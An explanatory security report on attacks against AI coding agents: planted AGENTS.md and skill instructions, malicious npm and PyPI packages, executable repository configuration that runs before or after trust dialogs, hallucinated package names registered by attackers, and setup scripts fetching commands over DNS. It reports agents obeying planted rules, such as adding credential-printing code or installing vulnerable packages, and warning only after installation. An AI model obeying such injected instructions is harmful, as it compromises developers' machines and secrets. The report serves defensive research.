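NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 24 July, OpenAI asked what the attack made possible beyond an ordinary compromised dependency and how visible the change would be in the diff. On 19 August, it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise risk beyond what attackers could already do with compromised dependencies and existing inference APIs (services that let a program query a language model), and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment because the attacker must already be able to run code.

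The library could have done a lot of damage on its own. It could have delayed the program by waiting five minutes inside its own function, or read any data the program passed to it. Since it could write AGENTS.md, it could probably also have edited the program's source, although the agent or the developer might have noticed a change that neither had made.

In mentioning inference APIs, OpenAI addresses a more ambitious attack, in which the library uses a language model to fit its changes to each victim's code. A library with internet access could query a model itself. The library in NVIDIA's container would have had trouble doing so because internet access was off, but the agent working on the project was already a capable model. An attacker could describe the change once and let the agent adapt it to code the attacker had never seen.

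The clearest difference is that the damage ends up in the team's own source code. A delay inside the library disappears when the team removes the library, but the delay that Codex wrote, with a plausible pull request to explain it, stays until someone finds it. A scanner that looks for known malicious packages is not designed to detect it. A team that discovered the bad library would therefore have to remove it and also review the code its agents wrote while it was installed. OpenAI's reply is convincing about the access an attacker gains, but it gives too little weight to how long the damage can last and how hard it may be to find.

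OpenAI also assumes in its reply that the library's code already runs. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, tested a case where the user only asks an agent to assess a library's code. Text in the library's files led both Claude Code and Codex to run the attacker's program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* dates this laboratory demonstration to July 2026 and lists GPT-5.5 among the affected models. Because the agent itself starts the attacker's program, the library's code doesn't need to be running already, which makes a compromised library more dangerous to someone who only wants to inspect it.

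### Reach into later tasks

NVIDIA ran the task in a new container and did not report using another. The planted file would normally disappear with the container unless Codex or the developer committed it. But OpenAI stores a container's state after setup for up to 12 hours to speed up later tasks, and in business workspaces everyone with access to the environment shares the stored copy. A library that ran its code during setup might leave an instruction file in that copy for a colleague's agent to read. NVIDIA's library probably couldn't have done this, because its function runs only when the program does.

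Altered code can also influence an agent's later work. Gadgil and colleagues planted a rule in an instruction file that required every new Python file to include code that prints the user's private login key. They then gave each agent two coding tasks, with an unrelated request in between. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, a small model, added the code in 6 of 10 first tasks and in all 10 second tasks. The researchers attribute the increase to the agent seeing the key-printing code in a file from the first task and becoming less suspicious of the rule. If they are right, deleting a planted instruction may not be enough while the code it produced remains in the project.

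Some agents refused to follow the rule but left it in the file. Opus 4.7 never added the code, but the rule remained at the end of all ten sequences, so a less resistant model might follow it later. Codex removed the rule in every sequence with GPT-5.2 and in eight of ten with GPT-5.5. But in a related test, Codex with GPT-5.2 made an instruction to install a vulnerable package more prominent by moving it from a background file into AGENTS.md.

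A library can also plant a hook that stays in the agent's settings after the package is removed, as SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* warns.

### Other agents and newer versions

NVIDIA tested only Codex and did not give a success rate. Cisco built a similar laboratory attack on Claude Code with a malicious npm package. When the agent installed the package with the user's approval, an install script rewrote Claude Code's memory files, the notes it keeps between sessions. The script also changed a hook whose output entered the agent's context with every prompt. The researchers then asked where to store an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. The agent recommended putting it directly in a shared source file and gave no security warning.

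Anthropic responded much as OpenAI had. It told Cisco that Claude Code trusts the user of the machine, including any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting their dependencies. But it also changed Claude Code, which since version 2.1.50 no longer places users' memories in the system prompt, the developer's basic instructions to the model. Cisco expects this to weaken the attack significantly, but a script running as the user can still edit the files.

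No source discussed here repeats NVIDIA's exact test on a current version of Codex. The closest test, by Gadgil and colleagues, also used an instruction file to make an agent add unwanted code. In single tasks, Codex added the key-printing code in three of ten attempts with GPT-5.2 and in none with GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a moderate success rate, since an attack that works a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

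GPT-5.5 was much less resistant when the planted instruction looked harmless. It installed an outdated package with known vulnerabilities in eight of ten attempts and recommended a particular credit card in all ten. Those instructions were in different files, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the model refuses instructions it recognises as harmful and follows many of the others. A five-minute delay is odd but doesn't expose a secret, and a shorter one could look like a normal wait for another program.

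OpenAI has since responded to some related attacks. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) showed that a planted instruction file could make the command-line version of Codex copy a user's cloud credentials when it ran without approval prompts. Current versions refuse such commands when they target a known credential location, but that fix wouldn't apply to a delay in source code.

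In August 2026, Novee researchers presented another attack, in which a writable AGENTS.md carried an attacker's instructions from one stage of an automated Codex workflow to the next. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. OpenAI had planned no changes after NVIDIA's report a year earlier. OpenAI's newer advice supports treating an instruction file as unsafe until someone checks who wrote it, but users with similar workflows still have to separate the stages themselves.

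## When does opening a repository run someone else's code?

A repository can include executable configuration, meaning settings files that can start commands. These commands run when a developer opens the folder in an editor or a coding agent, or does routine work there such as installing packages. Downloading the repository normally doesn't run them.

Editors and agents usually first show a trust dialog, which asks whether the user trusts the folder. Researchers have found ways to run code before the user answers. They also disagree with Anthropic about how much the user permits by answering "yes".

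### What triggers each kind of file

| Kind of file | What triggers it | Does the user get a choice first? |
|---|---|---|
| Session-start hook | Starting an agent session in the folder | Claude Code and Gemini CLI: once, through folder trust. Codex: folder trust, then a review of each hook |
| Editor task | Opening the folder in VS Code | Once, through folder trust |
| MCP server definition | Starting an agent session | Codex: folder trust only. Claude Code: a separate approval prompt, which a project's own settings have been able to answer in advance |
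| Environment setting | Starting a program that reads the variable | Claude Code: folder trust only |
| Package manager file | Installing dependencies, running tests or, in Ruby projects, almost any package command | No |

Once a user trusts a folder, Claude Code runs its session-start hooks in every later session without asking again. According to SafeDep, Claude Code has also run them without printing anything since version 2.1.0. Gemini CLI warns the user again if a hook's command changes.

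Codex has the strictest check on hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has stored a hash of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. But the hash doesn't cover the script that the hook runs, so an attacker can change the script without triggering a new review.

Editor tasks can run a repository's code without an agent. VS Code opens an unfamiliar folder in restricted mode and doesn't run the folder's tasks until the developer chooses to trust it.

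An MCP server definition names a program and the arguments to start it with. The agent starts a local server at the beginning of a session to get the server's list of tools, so the program is running before the model decides whether to use any of those tools.

Environment settings can be dangerous because some variables determine which program runs, or which files a programming language loads when it starts. Claude Code lets a project's settings file define variables for the session and for every program started within it.

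Package managers have no trust dialog. A project's test command can start any program, and developers and CI workflows run tests routinely. Composer, a package manager for PHP, can run a command the project specifies at every install. Ruby's Bundler reads a project's dependencies from a Gemfile, which is a Ruby program that runs whenever Bundler reads it. A cautious user can set Claude Code to require approval before it runs tests, but a request to run tests would not look unusual to that user.

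### After trust, before the first prompt

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports two laboratory demonstrations in which a repository ran code without declaring a hook. The researchers found that an attacker could avoid Codex's hook review by defining an MCP server instead. As soon as the user trusted the folder, Codex started the program named in the definition, before the user typed anything or the model responded, and without asking for a second approval.

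The Claude Code test used Git, the program that tracks changes to a repository. Claude Code automatically runs Git at startup to gather information about the project. It calls the program by name, "git", without giving its location, so the operating system searches a list of folders in order. That list is stored in an environment variable, which the project's settings file can change. The researchers put a folder from the repository at the front of the list, with their own program named "git" inside, and Claude Code ran that program. It could then pass each request to the real Git, so the session carried on normally.

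A reviewer who searched either repository for hooks would have found nothing. Datadog Security Labs offers a search for the settings most likely to start code, but warns that an empty result doesn't prove a repository is safe. Any program can attach a meaning to a variable, so a list of dangerous names will always be incomplete. Datadog also suggests watching for agents that start Git, Python or a command shell from inside the project folder, especially before the first prompt. Legitimate sessions do some of this too, so a useful alert has to require more than one of these signs.

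The main advice is to treat trusting a folder as equivalent to running its setup script. A developer who wouldn't run the script should open the project in a disposable environment that holds no credentials. This is sensible, though it requires more of developers than the word "trust" suggests.

### Claude Code flaws that came before the answer

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes vulnerabilities in which Claude Code acted on a repository's settings before the user had answered the trust dialog, whereas in the Datadog tests the user had at least agreed to something. Donenfeld and Vanunu, who work for the security company Check Point, reported three problems to Anthropic between July and October 2025. Anthropic fixed all of them before the findings became public in February 2026.

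The first problem involved a hook, which opened the researchers' test program as soon as they accepted the dialog. They had expected Claude Code to ask for permission before running the hook, because the dialog mentioned running files "with your permission" and Claude Code did ask before running ordinary shell commands. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning and published a security advisory.

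Donenfeld and Vanunu found CVE-2025-59536 in the handling of MCP servers, though it is sometimes confused with this hook problem. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws.) Two settings let a project approve its own servers in advance, so that a team doesn't have to approve them on every machine. When the researchers put these settings in a repository, the server's start command ran while the trust dialog was still open, so choosing not to trust the folder would not have prevented it.

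Anthropic's fix requires the user's approval for servers, regardless of the repository's settings. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the first safe version, and an assessment attached to the record on 3 October 2025 reports no exploitation. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

CVE-2026-21852 exposed a user's API key without running any of the attacker's code. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's servers, but a repository could set an environment variable that redirected them to the attacker's server. Each request carried the key in readable form. Anthropic's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, said that "Claude Code would issue API requests before showing the trust prompt".

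This flaw has a lower severity score, 5.3, but it could affect more than one person. In a test workspace, Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key gave access to files uploaded with a different key. If a team shares a workspace, an attacker with one stolen key could read, delete or add to colleagues' files. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65.

Accounts of that fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu say that Claude Code now sends nothing until the user accepts the dialog. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, says that Anthropic blocked the setting in project files altogether. If the first account is right, a repository could still redirect requests once the user has trusted it.

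MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which plugins for Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, could run before the user accepted Claude Code's dialog. The flaw affected machines with Yarn 3.0 or later, and Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 1.0.39.

Updating Claude Code fixes these flaws, but a hook can still run once the user trusts the folder. SafeDep connects the two Check Point CVEs with the hooks that the Miasma worm planted, but those hooks ran only after the user accepted the trust dialog, so they needed neither flaw.

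### Does trusting a folder mean consenting to what it runs?

Adversa AI tested a repository that defined an MCP server and contained settings to approve it in advance. In Claude Code 2.1.129, pressing Enter once accepted the trust dialog and started the server. The server ran with the developer's full permissions, including access to login keys and other projects on the same machine.

According to Adversa AI, Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, so a user who accepts it has consented to everything in the settings and server files. On this view, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the user answered the dialog, but the boundary is working as intended when code runs after the user accepts. VentureBeat describes this as a pattern in Anthropic's responses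 to several researchers. OX Security reported a weakness in how agents start MCP servers, which Anthropic also described as "expected".

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users can't give informed consent if the dialog doesn't show what they are consenting to. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that a project's MCP file could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with its MCP servers turned off. The dialog in the version Adversa AI tested asked whether the user had created or trusted the project. It said Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but did not mention MCP servers. The word "here" is also misleading, since a server can reach files outside the project.

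The other tools Adversa AI tested had much the same problem. Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI all started a project's MCP servers once the user accepted the trust dialog, and all made trust the default answer. Serge Malenkovich, a communications adviser at the company, told SecurityWeek, "One Enter keypress is enough on any of them." The dialogs varied in detail. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor warned about MCP servers without listing them, and Copilot CLI's question was as general as Claude Code's.

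Adversa AI also points to an inconsistency within Claude Code. If a project's configuration was set to turn off permission checks for the agent's built-in tools, the user saw a separate red warning that defaulted to refusal. If it approved an MCP server in advance, the user saw no such warning, even though the server could run without any decision by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings work on different surfaces, and that an extra layer of defence on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other.

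Adversa AI has the stronger argument on consent. Anthropic's position is clear about who is responsible, and a vendor can't inspect every repository its customers open. But in the 2025 hook problem, the code also ran after the user had accepted, and Anthropic published a security advisory and fixed the problem by making the warning clearer. That response is hard to reconcile with the idea that the wording is a minor matter.

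Even a better dialog probably couldn't list everything that might run. A list of MCP servers, for example, would not have exposed the false Git program in Datadog's test. It would be more practical for the dialog to say plainly that a trusted folder can start programs with the user's full permissions before the user types anything. SafeDep compares the way developers accept trust prompts to dismissing a cookie banner, and none of the research discussed here tests whether they would answer differently after reading such a warning.

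Claude Code has changed since Adversa AI's test. According to Anthropic's current documentation, servers in a project's MCP file have their own approval prompt, which some sessions skip. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that, from August, moving to a different folder during a session also loaded that folder's settings and hooks, while its MCP servers went through the normal approval prompt. Neither source makes clear whether a repository can still answer that prompt in advance.

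Nobody sees a dialog in a CI workflow, so it is less clear that anyone consented to running the code. Adversa AI tested Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in such workflows. The Action automatically approved the project's MCP servers, so a repository only had to define a server for it to run. In a test repository, the researchers' server sent them all the workflow's environment variables, including a secret they had planted. A project's owners choose to run the agent on outside contributions, but they make that choice before the changes are written. Adversa AI advises running the agent only on branches whose changes a person has reviewed.

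For developers' own machines, the company recommends a managed settings file, which an administrator or the machine's owner stores outside any project. The file has the highest priority in Claude Code, so a repository can't override it. It can turn off advance approval for every project on the machine, but that alone would not stop hooks or the change to Git's location.

### Settings that change after the user agrees

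The files in a folder can change after a developer has trusted it. SafeDep notes that Claude Code shows no new dialog when someone downloads a malicious change into a folder they already trust. Adversa AI later described an attack called SymJack, which leads the agent itself to write the dangerous settings after the user has trusted the folder.

*Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind AIShellJack, studies this route in more detail. The attack begins when a user asks an agent to set something up, such as a new MCP server, and the agent follows installation instructions that an attacker has altered. Those instructions lead the agent to add an extra command to the server's start command in a configuration file. The edit looks normal because the user expects the agent to change that file. The real server still works, and the extra command runs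 whenever the editor starts it, perhaps days after the conversation has ended.

The researchers tested nine combinations of agent and editor in a laboratory, including Cline and GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Windsurf, Trae and Zed. The planted command ran in all of them except Cursor. The researchers think Cursor filtered the particular way they had joined the two commands, and expect it to remain vulnerable through other configuration files.

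With automatic approval off, the eight successful attacks needed one to five user approvals each. With it on, six needed none and one needed a single approval. The eighth product, Copilot in JetBrains editors, had no automatic approval. Turning automatic approval off gave only limited protection, because a user could approve the edit as part of the installation without noticing the extra command. Most products did not show the full command when they later started the server.

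The study also surveyed 124 users of AI coding editors, recruited through developer communities and academic forums. About 80% had let an agent configure a development environment from a project's instructions or were very willing to, and 73% said the same about changing editor settings. More than 31% turned on automatic approval for long tasks. Respondents may use agents more than most developers do, but the results suggest that the situation the attack requires is common.

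Microsoft, which makes Copilot, and ByteDance, which makes Trae, confirmed the vulnerability. The tests used products from 2025, so they don't show how current versions would perform. They recorded whether the attack worked in each product but didn't measure a success rate over repeated attempts. The underlying problem is likely to outlast the tested versions, because a user who asks for a new tool has to let the agent write a command somewhere.

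Copilot could edit files only within the current project in VS Code, but anywhere on the machine in JetBrains editors, so a change could reach further there. Restricting edits to the project folder gives little protection when the configuration file is in that folder. If the developer shares the altered file with colleagues, the change can spread, as worms have spread through similar files.

### How common are risky settings?

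In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) looked for risky declarations in public repositories. They began with 9,295 candidates on GitHub and removed duplicates, repositories with little agent configuration, and those whose scans failed. This left 3,171 repositories: 2,660 "setups", which combine at least two kinds of component such as skills and MCP settings, and 511 collections of skills.

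A scanner checked each repository against fixed rules, and a second program rechecked the flagged results. A language model judged whether to keep findings that were disputed or depended on context. One of the researchers then reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with the final labels in 93.3% of 743 cases, but in only 70.7% of the 157 cases that had needed the model's judgement.

The researchers found at least one of three security exposures in 409 setups, or 15.4%:

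| Exposure | Setups affected | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | A later start may run different code from the same settings file |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 (2.5%) | The agent may run many commands without asking |
| Skill with broad tool permission | 101 (3.8%) | The agent may use powerful tools without asking while the skill is active |

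Missing version numbers are the finding most relevant to trust dialogs. Among the 1,063 setups with MCP settings, 24.5% contained a package with no fixed version. A user could read the settings file and trust the folder, and a later session could still start a newer version of the package. Rechecking the file wouldn't reveal this, because the file would be unchanged. Pinning the version prevents this for the package, but its dependencies need pinning too.

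These figures count settings, and a risky setting does not prove an attack. A team may have good reasons to grant broad permissions on an isolated machine. Kapner and colleagues did not run the configurations or check whether an attacker controlled any of the packages. They also did not count session-start hooks that launch code, so the 15.4% is not the share of repositories that run something when a developer opens them. The sample also favours projects that advertise their agent tools, and private company repositories may be quite different.

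The scanner raised some false alarms. It first classed broad permission for a common file-search command as dangerous because that command can start other programs. Claude Code's documentation excludes that use from automatic approval, so the researchers removed 62 findings. The second program had made the same mistake. Another experimental check flagged six repositories for possibly sending credentials over the network. On inspection, one was code that counted tokens of text, and the other five were ordinary uses of a key with the service that had issued it.

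## How do agents come to install malicious packages?

Executable configuration can run an attacker's code as soon as a developer opens a folder, but a malicious package does nothing until someone installs it. Coding agents install packages all the time, and they can end up with a malicious one in three main ways. The model may invent a package name that an attacker has registered. An attacker may plant text that steers the model towards a chosen package. Or the agent may follow a project's own setup instructions after an attacker has written or edited them. (Attackers also hijack legitimate packages, so an agent can choose correctly and still install malware.)

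Researchers who study these routes count different events. A model names a package when it writes an import statement for it or suggests installing it. The agent installs the package when it runs a package manager. The package's code runs either during installation, through an install script, or later, when a program imports it. Studies of invented package names usually count only the naming, so a 5% rate doesn't mean attackers could compromise 5% of projects.

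### Package names that models invent

Language models generate plausible text, so they can suggest names of packages that don't exist. Anyone with an email address can upload to npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can therefore register an invented name and wait for a model to suggest it. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the problem in 2023, and Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for it in April 2025.

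*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) was the first large measurement of how often language models invent packages. Some of the prompts came from popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest. Sixteen models responded with 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and the researchers checked which of the packages existed. On average, commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models 21.7%. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

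A name that a model invents only once is nearly useless to an attacker, because nobody else is likely to receive the same suggestion. Slashdot reports that 43% of the invented names in this study came up in more than one query. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that an attacker can query the same models that developers use, collect the names that recur and register them in advance. Registry logs are another source of useful names, because they record requests for packages that don't exist. Registry operators could use the same logs to block those names before attackers register them.

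### How often do newer models do it?

The models in that study are now at least two years old. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, close to the rate for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with openly available weights, was no longer an outlier. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented name.

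These rates depend on the counting method. Churilov's earlier versions reported 4.6% to 6.1%, and he lowered the figures by about a fifth after checking each name against the live registries. The largest correction came from Python packages whose import name differs from their registry name. For example, code correctly imports "skimage" from a package registered as scikit-image. Trying to install the import name can still be dangerous, because the package manager will fetch whatever is registered under it.

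*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names, or 21.7%. Half of the flagged names, including "skimage", existed on PyPI but had suspicious details. The other half were missing from PyPI, so the models invented about 11% of the names, half the headline figure.

Small models still hallucinate packages much more often than the leading ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. A team that runs a small model locally to keep its code private may face more of this risk.

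### Do attackers register the names?

Churilov found 104 package names that all five models he tested had invented, so a single malicious package using one of them could reach customers of four AI companies. Outsiders can't register every name, because four are in a section of npm reserved for one organisation. PyPI's rules also blocked many names on an earlier version of the list.

About six months after Churilov collected the responses, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware. He examined little more than the public descriptions of the rest, and researchers may have reserved some of them harmlessly. He also found at least 23 names that had hosted malware before his tests. The registries had removed those packages, but the models still suggested them.

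His list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, which let him test whether publication attracts attackers. Names on the list were no more likely to be registered than comparable names that had stayed private, but the groups were so small that the comparison could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10%. The results suggest that attackers aren't rushing to register invented names, although one popular name is enough to cause a lot of harm.

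### Do agents check that a package exists?

None of these rates comes from an agent that could search a registry before answering. Churilov excludes such agents from his conclusions because looking names up might eliminate the problem. The nearest evidence comes from *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, which also tested looking up relevant information and adding it to the prompt. This method, called retrieval, reduced the average rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. In a small test, *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* gave agents a project that used Celery, a well-known Python package, without saying which package to install. All seven models chose correctly every time, but a popular package is an easy case. It remains unclear how often a current agent with registry access would install an invented name.

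Agents get some protection from trial and error. If nobody has registered a package name, the installation fails and the agent looks for an alternative. In one of the study's tests in Rust, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 corrected a misspelled name only because the build had failed. This protection disappears once an attacker registers the name, because the installation then succeeds. Spracklen and colleagues argue that any tool that only checks whether a package exists has the same weakness.

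### From a suggestion to a colleague's machine

Suppose the developer of the date library asks an agent to add support for time zones. The model recommends a package whose name it has invented, and an attacker registered that name a month ago. The agent adds an import statement to the source code and installs the package. If the package has an install script and the package manager lets it run, the attacker's code executes on the developer's machine immediately. Otherwise it executes when the agent runs the tests, because they load the code that imports the package.

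The package manager also adds the package's name to the project's list of dependencies and records the exact version and a hash of the contents in a lockfile, which determines what other machines install. If the attacker's package really does handle time zones, the tests pass and the developer commits everything.

A colleague then copies the repository and installs its dependencies. The package manager downloads the version in the lockfile and checks it against the hash recorded there. The hash matches because the lockfile has listed the attacker's package from the start. The malicious code now runs on a second machine, whose owner may never have used an AI model. Because the version is pinned, the project's CI workflow will install the same package.

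Spracklen and colleagues cite a similar case involving a harmless package, which Lanyado published under an invented name as an experiment. Other projects began to depend on it. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, reports more than 30,000 downloads in three months, apparently of the same package. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people who installed it may be much lower. The post adds that the name appeared in the installation instructions of a large technology company's public repository. Anyone who followed those instructions would have installed the package, with or without an AI model.

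### Steering the model with a skill

An attacker who doesn't want to wait for a useful mistake can try to cause one. Forever Security's customer had an instruction file that simply called for a malicious package. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, tested a more elaborate method in the laboratory, using a skill. (They are not the researchers behind AIShellJack or the Cuckoo Attack.)

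The researchers started with an ordinary coding skill and left its text intact, so that it kept its apparent purpose. They then added a short passage, in the style of a company security policy, that favoured the attacker's package. A language model wrote the passage, and the researchers' system tested the skill on coding tasks and scored the results. The system stored the approaches that worked and used them to write better passages over ten rounds.

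The target was a made-up package with a name similar to "requests", a popular Python package for fetching web pages. The researchers tested five open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder) on Python prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had published. The largest Qwen model named the attacker's package most often, in 62% to 100% of responses depending on the set of prompts, and Phi-4-mini least often, in 21% to 36%. A plain recommendation of the package produced lower rates, from 1.5% to 87.5%, in all 20 comparisons.

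The skill also worked on tasks it had not been tuned for. The researchers set aside a tenth of the prompts from tuning, and the success rates on these were about the same as on the others. Skills tuned on tasks in one of three subjects (web requests, scientific computing and web applications) also worked on the other two. Skills tuned on one model often worked on another. Some of the test sets seem to have contained only a few dozen prompts, so small differences between the rates mean little.

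These rates measure how easily the models can be influenced more than how well an attacker could hide the influence. The scoring system can reward inconspicuous wording and reject passages that name the package openly, but the researchers turned both features off for their main results to find the highest possible success rate. When they removed the package's name or reduced it to initials, success fell to zero. A reviewer who looks up every package mentioned in a skill would therefore have a good chance of noticing the attack.

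Automated reviewers did less well. None of the three tools that analyse a skill without running it classified the skills as malicious, although one reported a low risk. Only one of four tools that use language models or similar classifiers detected them. A commercial sandbox, which runs a skill and monitors what it does, also detected them. The researchers then revised one skill using feedback from these two successful tools. The first of these tools no longer reported a problem, and the sandbox lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revised skill still succeeded in about 66% of tests.

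Liu and colleagues measured how often models named the package, but did not test a full attack that ended in installation. All five models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers tested no commercial coding agent. A current agent might follow the skill just as readily, or it might look up the unfamiliar package and treat it as suspicious.

### Following a project's setup instructions

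*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* comes closer to measuring actual compromises because its researchers recorded what agents installed. They edited the setup files of small Python projects, such as the README (a project's introductory document) and the list of dependencies. They then asked each agent to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the project worked. The request included no security warning.

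The researchers tested nine combinations of agent and model in June 2026. Claude Code ran with three Claude models, GitHub's Copilot CLI with two of those three, and Codex with three OpenAI models. Cursor selected its own model. An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything. The table totals the results across all nine.

| What the attacker changed | Runs in which the agent caught it |
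|---|---|
| An obviously misspelled package name in the README | 268 of 270 |
| A real name with its hyphen or dot changed | 217 of 270 |
| A misspelled name with a plausible explanation | 234 of 270 |
| An extra registry with a fake, newer version of a common package | 55 of 90 |
| An untrusted registry on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| An untrusted registry on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| An extra registry hidden in the dependency list | 25 of 90 |
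| A build file that redirects the package manager | 30 of 90 |
| A package version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |

Agents were much better at spotting wrong package names than wrong package sources. The researchers suggest this is because training data contains many warnings about misspelled packages but few about registries. Extra registries are also common in legitimate projects, and the option that adds one appears in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub. An agent that treated every extra registry as an attack would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

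The same model could behave very differently in another agent. On identical projects, Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the agent's own machine in all ten runs with Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 with Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 caught the registry on the internet in every Copilot CLI run, but in none of the Claude Code runs. The researchers think Claude Code gave the model a chance to reconsider before it ran a command, while Copilot CLI's built-in instructions made it cautious about unfamiliar websites. Testing a model alone therefore can't establish how safely an agent will install packages.

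Agents sometimes warned about a package only after trying to install it. In the tests of package names, they tried to install the attacker's package in 91 of 1,080 runs, and in 68 of those they noticed the problem afterwards. The names were unregistered, so nothing harmful happened, but a real package could have run its install script before the agent noticed. A user who reads the late warning may think the agent prevented the attack.

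Security reminders helped only with the problem they mentioned. Without a reminder, Codex missed the hidden registry in every run, but it caught the registry in 93% of runs when told to check package sources. The same reminder did not help catch vulnerable versions. With a separate reminder to check versions, Sonnet 4.6 caught all ten cases, up from two.

### Why scanning the code isn't enough

Many security tools look for malicious code in a project or its packages. They can miss a malicious package that the agent downloads from an attacker's registry, because the project itself may contain only the registry's web address. Checking the official package of the same name won't reveal the malicious code either, because the agent installs a different file.

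One of the attacks exploits how pip, Python's package manager, chooses between registries. The README gives a believable reason to add a private registry, which holds a package the project needs. That registry also offers a fake copy of pytest, a popular testing tool, with a very high version number. pip looks in both the public and private registries and installs the higher version. The instructions spell "pytest" correctly, so a check of the name would pass.

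A scanner can catch a redirected registry if it obtains the same file the agent is about to install. Opus 4.8 did this in some of its Claude Code runs by downloading the suspicious package without installing it. It found code that looked for passwords and keys, and refused to continue.

Unlike a malicious package, a vulnerable version contains the real maintainers' code with an accidental flaw. It has no malicious code to find, so someone has to look the version up in a database of known vulnerabilities. The agents installed the vulnerable version in every run, even though the models could describe the flaws when asked directly. With Claude Code, Opus 4.8 named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installation. Even then, the warning gives the developer a chance to upgrade before anyone exploits the flaw.

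npm looks up known vulnerabilities automatically and prints a warning after it installs a package. In a separate test with 20 vulnerable packages, Opus 4.8 passed this warning on to the user every time, while GPT-5.5 did so once. Showing npm's output directly to the developer would remove the need to rely on the model.

The researchers also wrote a program that checks a package's name, source and version before Claude Code can run an installation command. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried, but they had designed it with those attacks in mind. The attack it missed was the misleading error message that every agent had refused to follow. The program also misses installation methods that don't name the package in the command.

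### Harmful content that arrives at run time

A project can also fetch its harmful content after the agent has read the files. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), from Mozilla's AI security research programme 0DIN, demonstrates this against Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes the June 2026 demonstration as a proof of concept. Neither account gives a success rate or reports an attack on real users.

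The researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The agent read the setup notes and installed the project's requirements. When it tried to use the software, it got an error message with an instruction to run an initialisation step first. The setup notes also listed this step, and Claude Code ran it. The step started a script that fetched text from DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and executed that text as a command. The command gave the researchers remote control of the machine with the developer's permissions.

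Unlike the agents in *Setup Complete*, Claude Code took the step suggested in the error message, probably because the same step was in the project's instructions and there was no inconsistency to notice. A developer who followed the instructions by hand would also have been compromised.

The harmful command was never in the repository, and an attacker could change it at any time without altering the project. Hall and Engelbrecht conclude that code review and scanners would not detect it. That is true of the command itself, but the script openly executed whatever text it received. A careful reviewer, or a scanner with a rule against this, could flag the script without knowing the text in advance.

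The researchers recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including scripts and downloaded content. This would help, but an attacker could change the content between the preview and the run unless the agent executes the exact copy it showed. They also advise developers to treat the setup instructions of an unfamiliar project as untrusted code, whatever their agent recommends.

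## Can a reviewed plugin, skill or tool server turn malicious?

A plugin, skill or MCP server can turn malicious long after someone has reviewed it. Most approvals apply to a name or to the copy the reviewer saw. Months later, the author may have published updates, someone else may have taken over the repository, or a web page that the plugin directs the agent to read may have changed. The operator of a remote MCP server can change what the server sends at any time, and the user has nothing new to install or inspect.

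Criminals have published harmless skills and added malicious code to them later. The usual protection is to pin a plugin to one exact copy, but in 2026 researchers found that four major coding agents did not check that they had received that copy.

### What an approval covers

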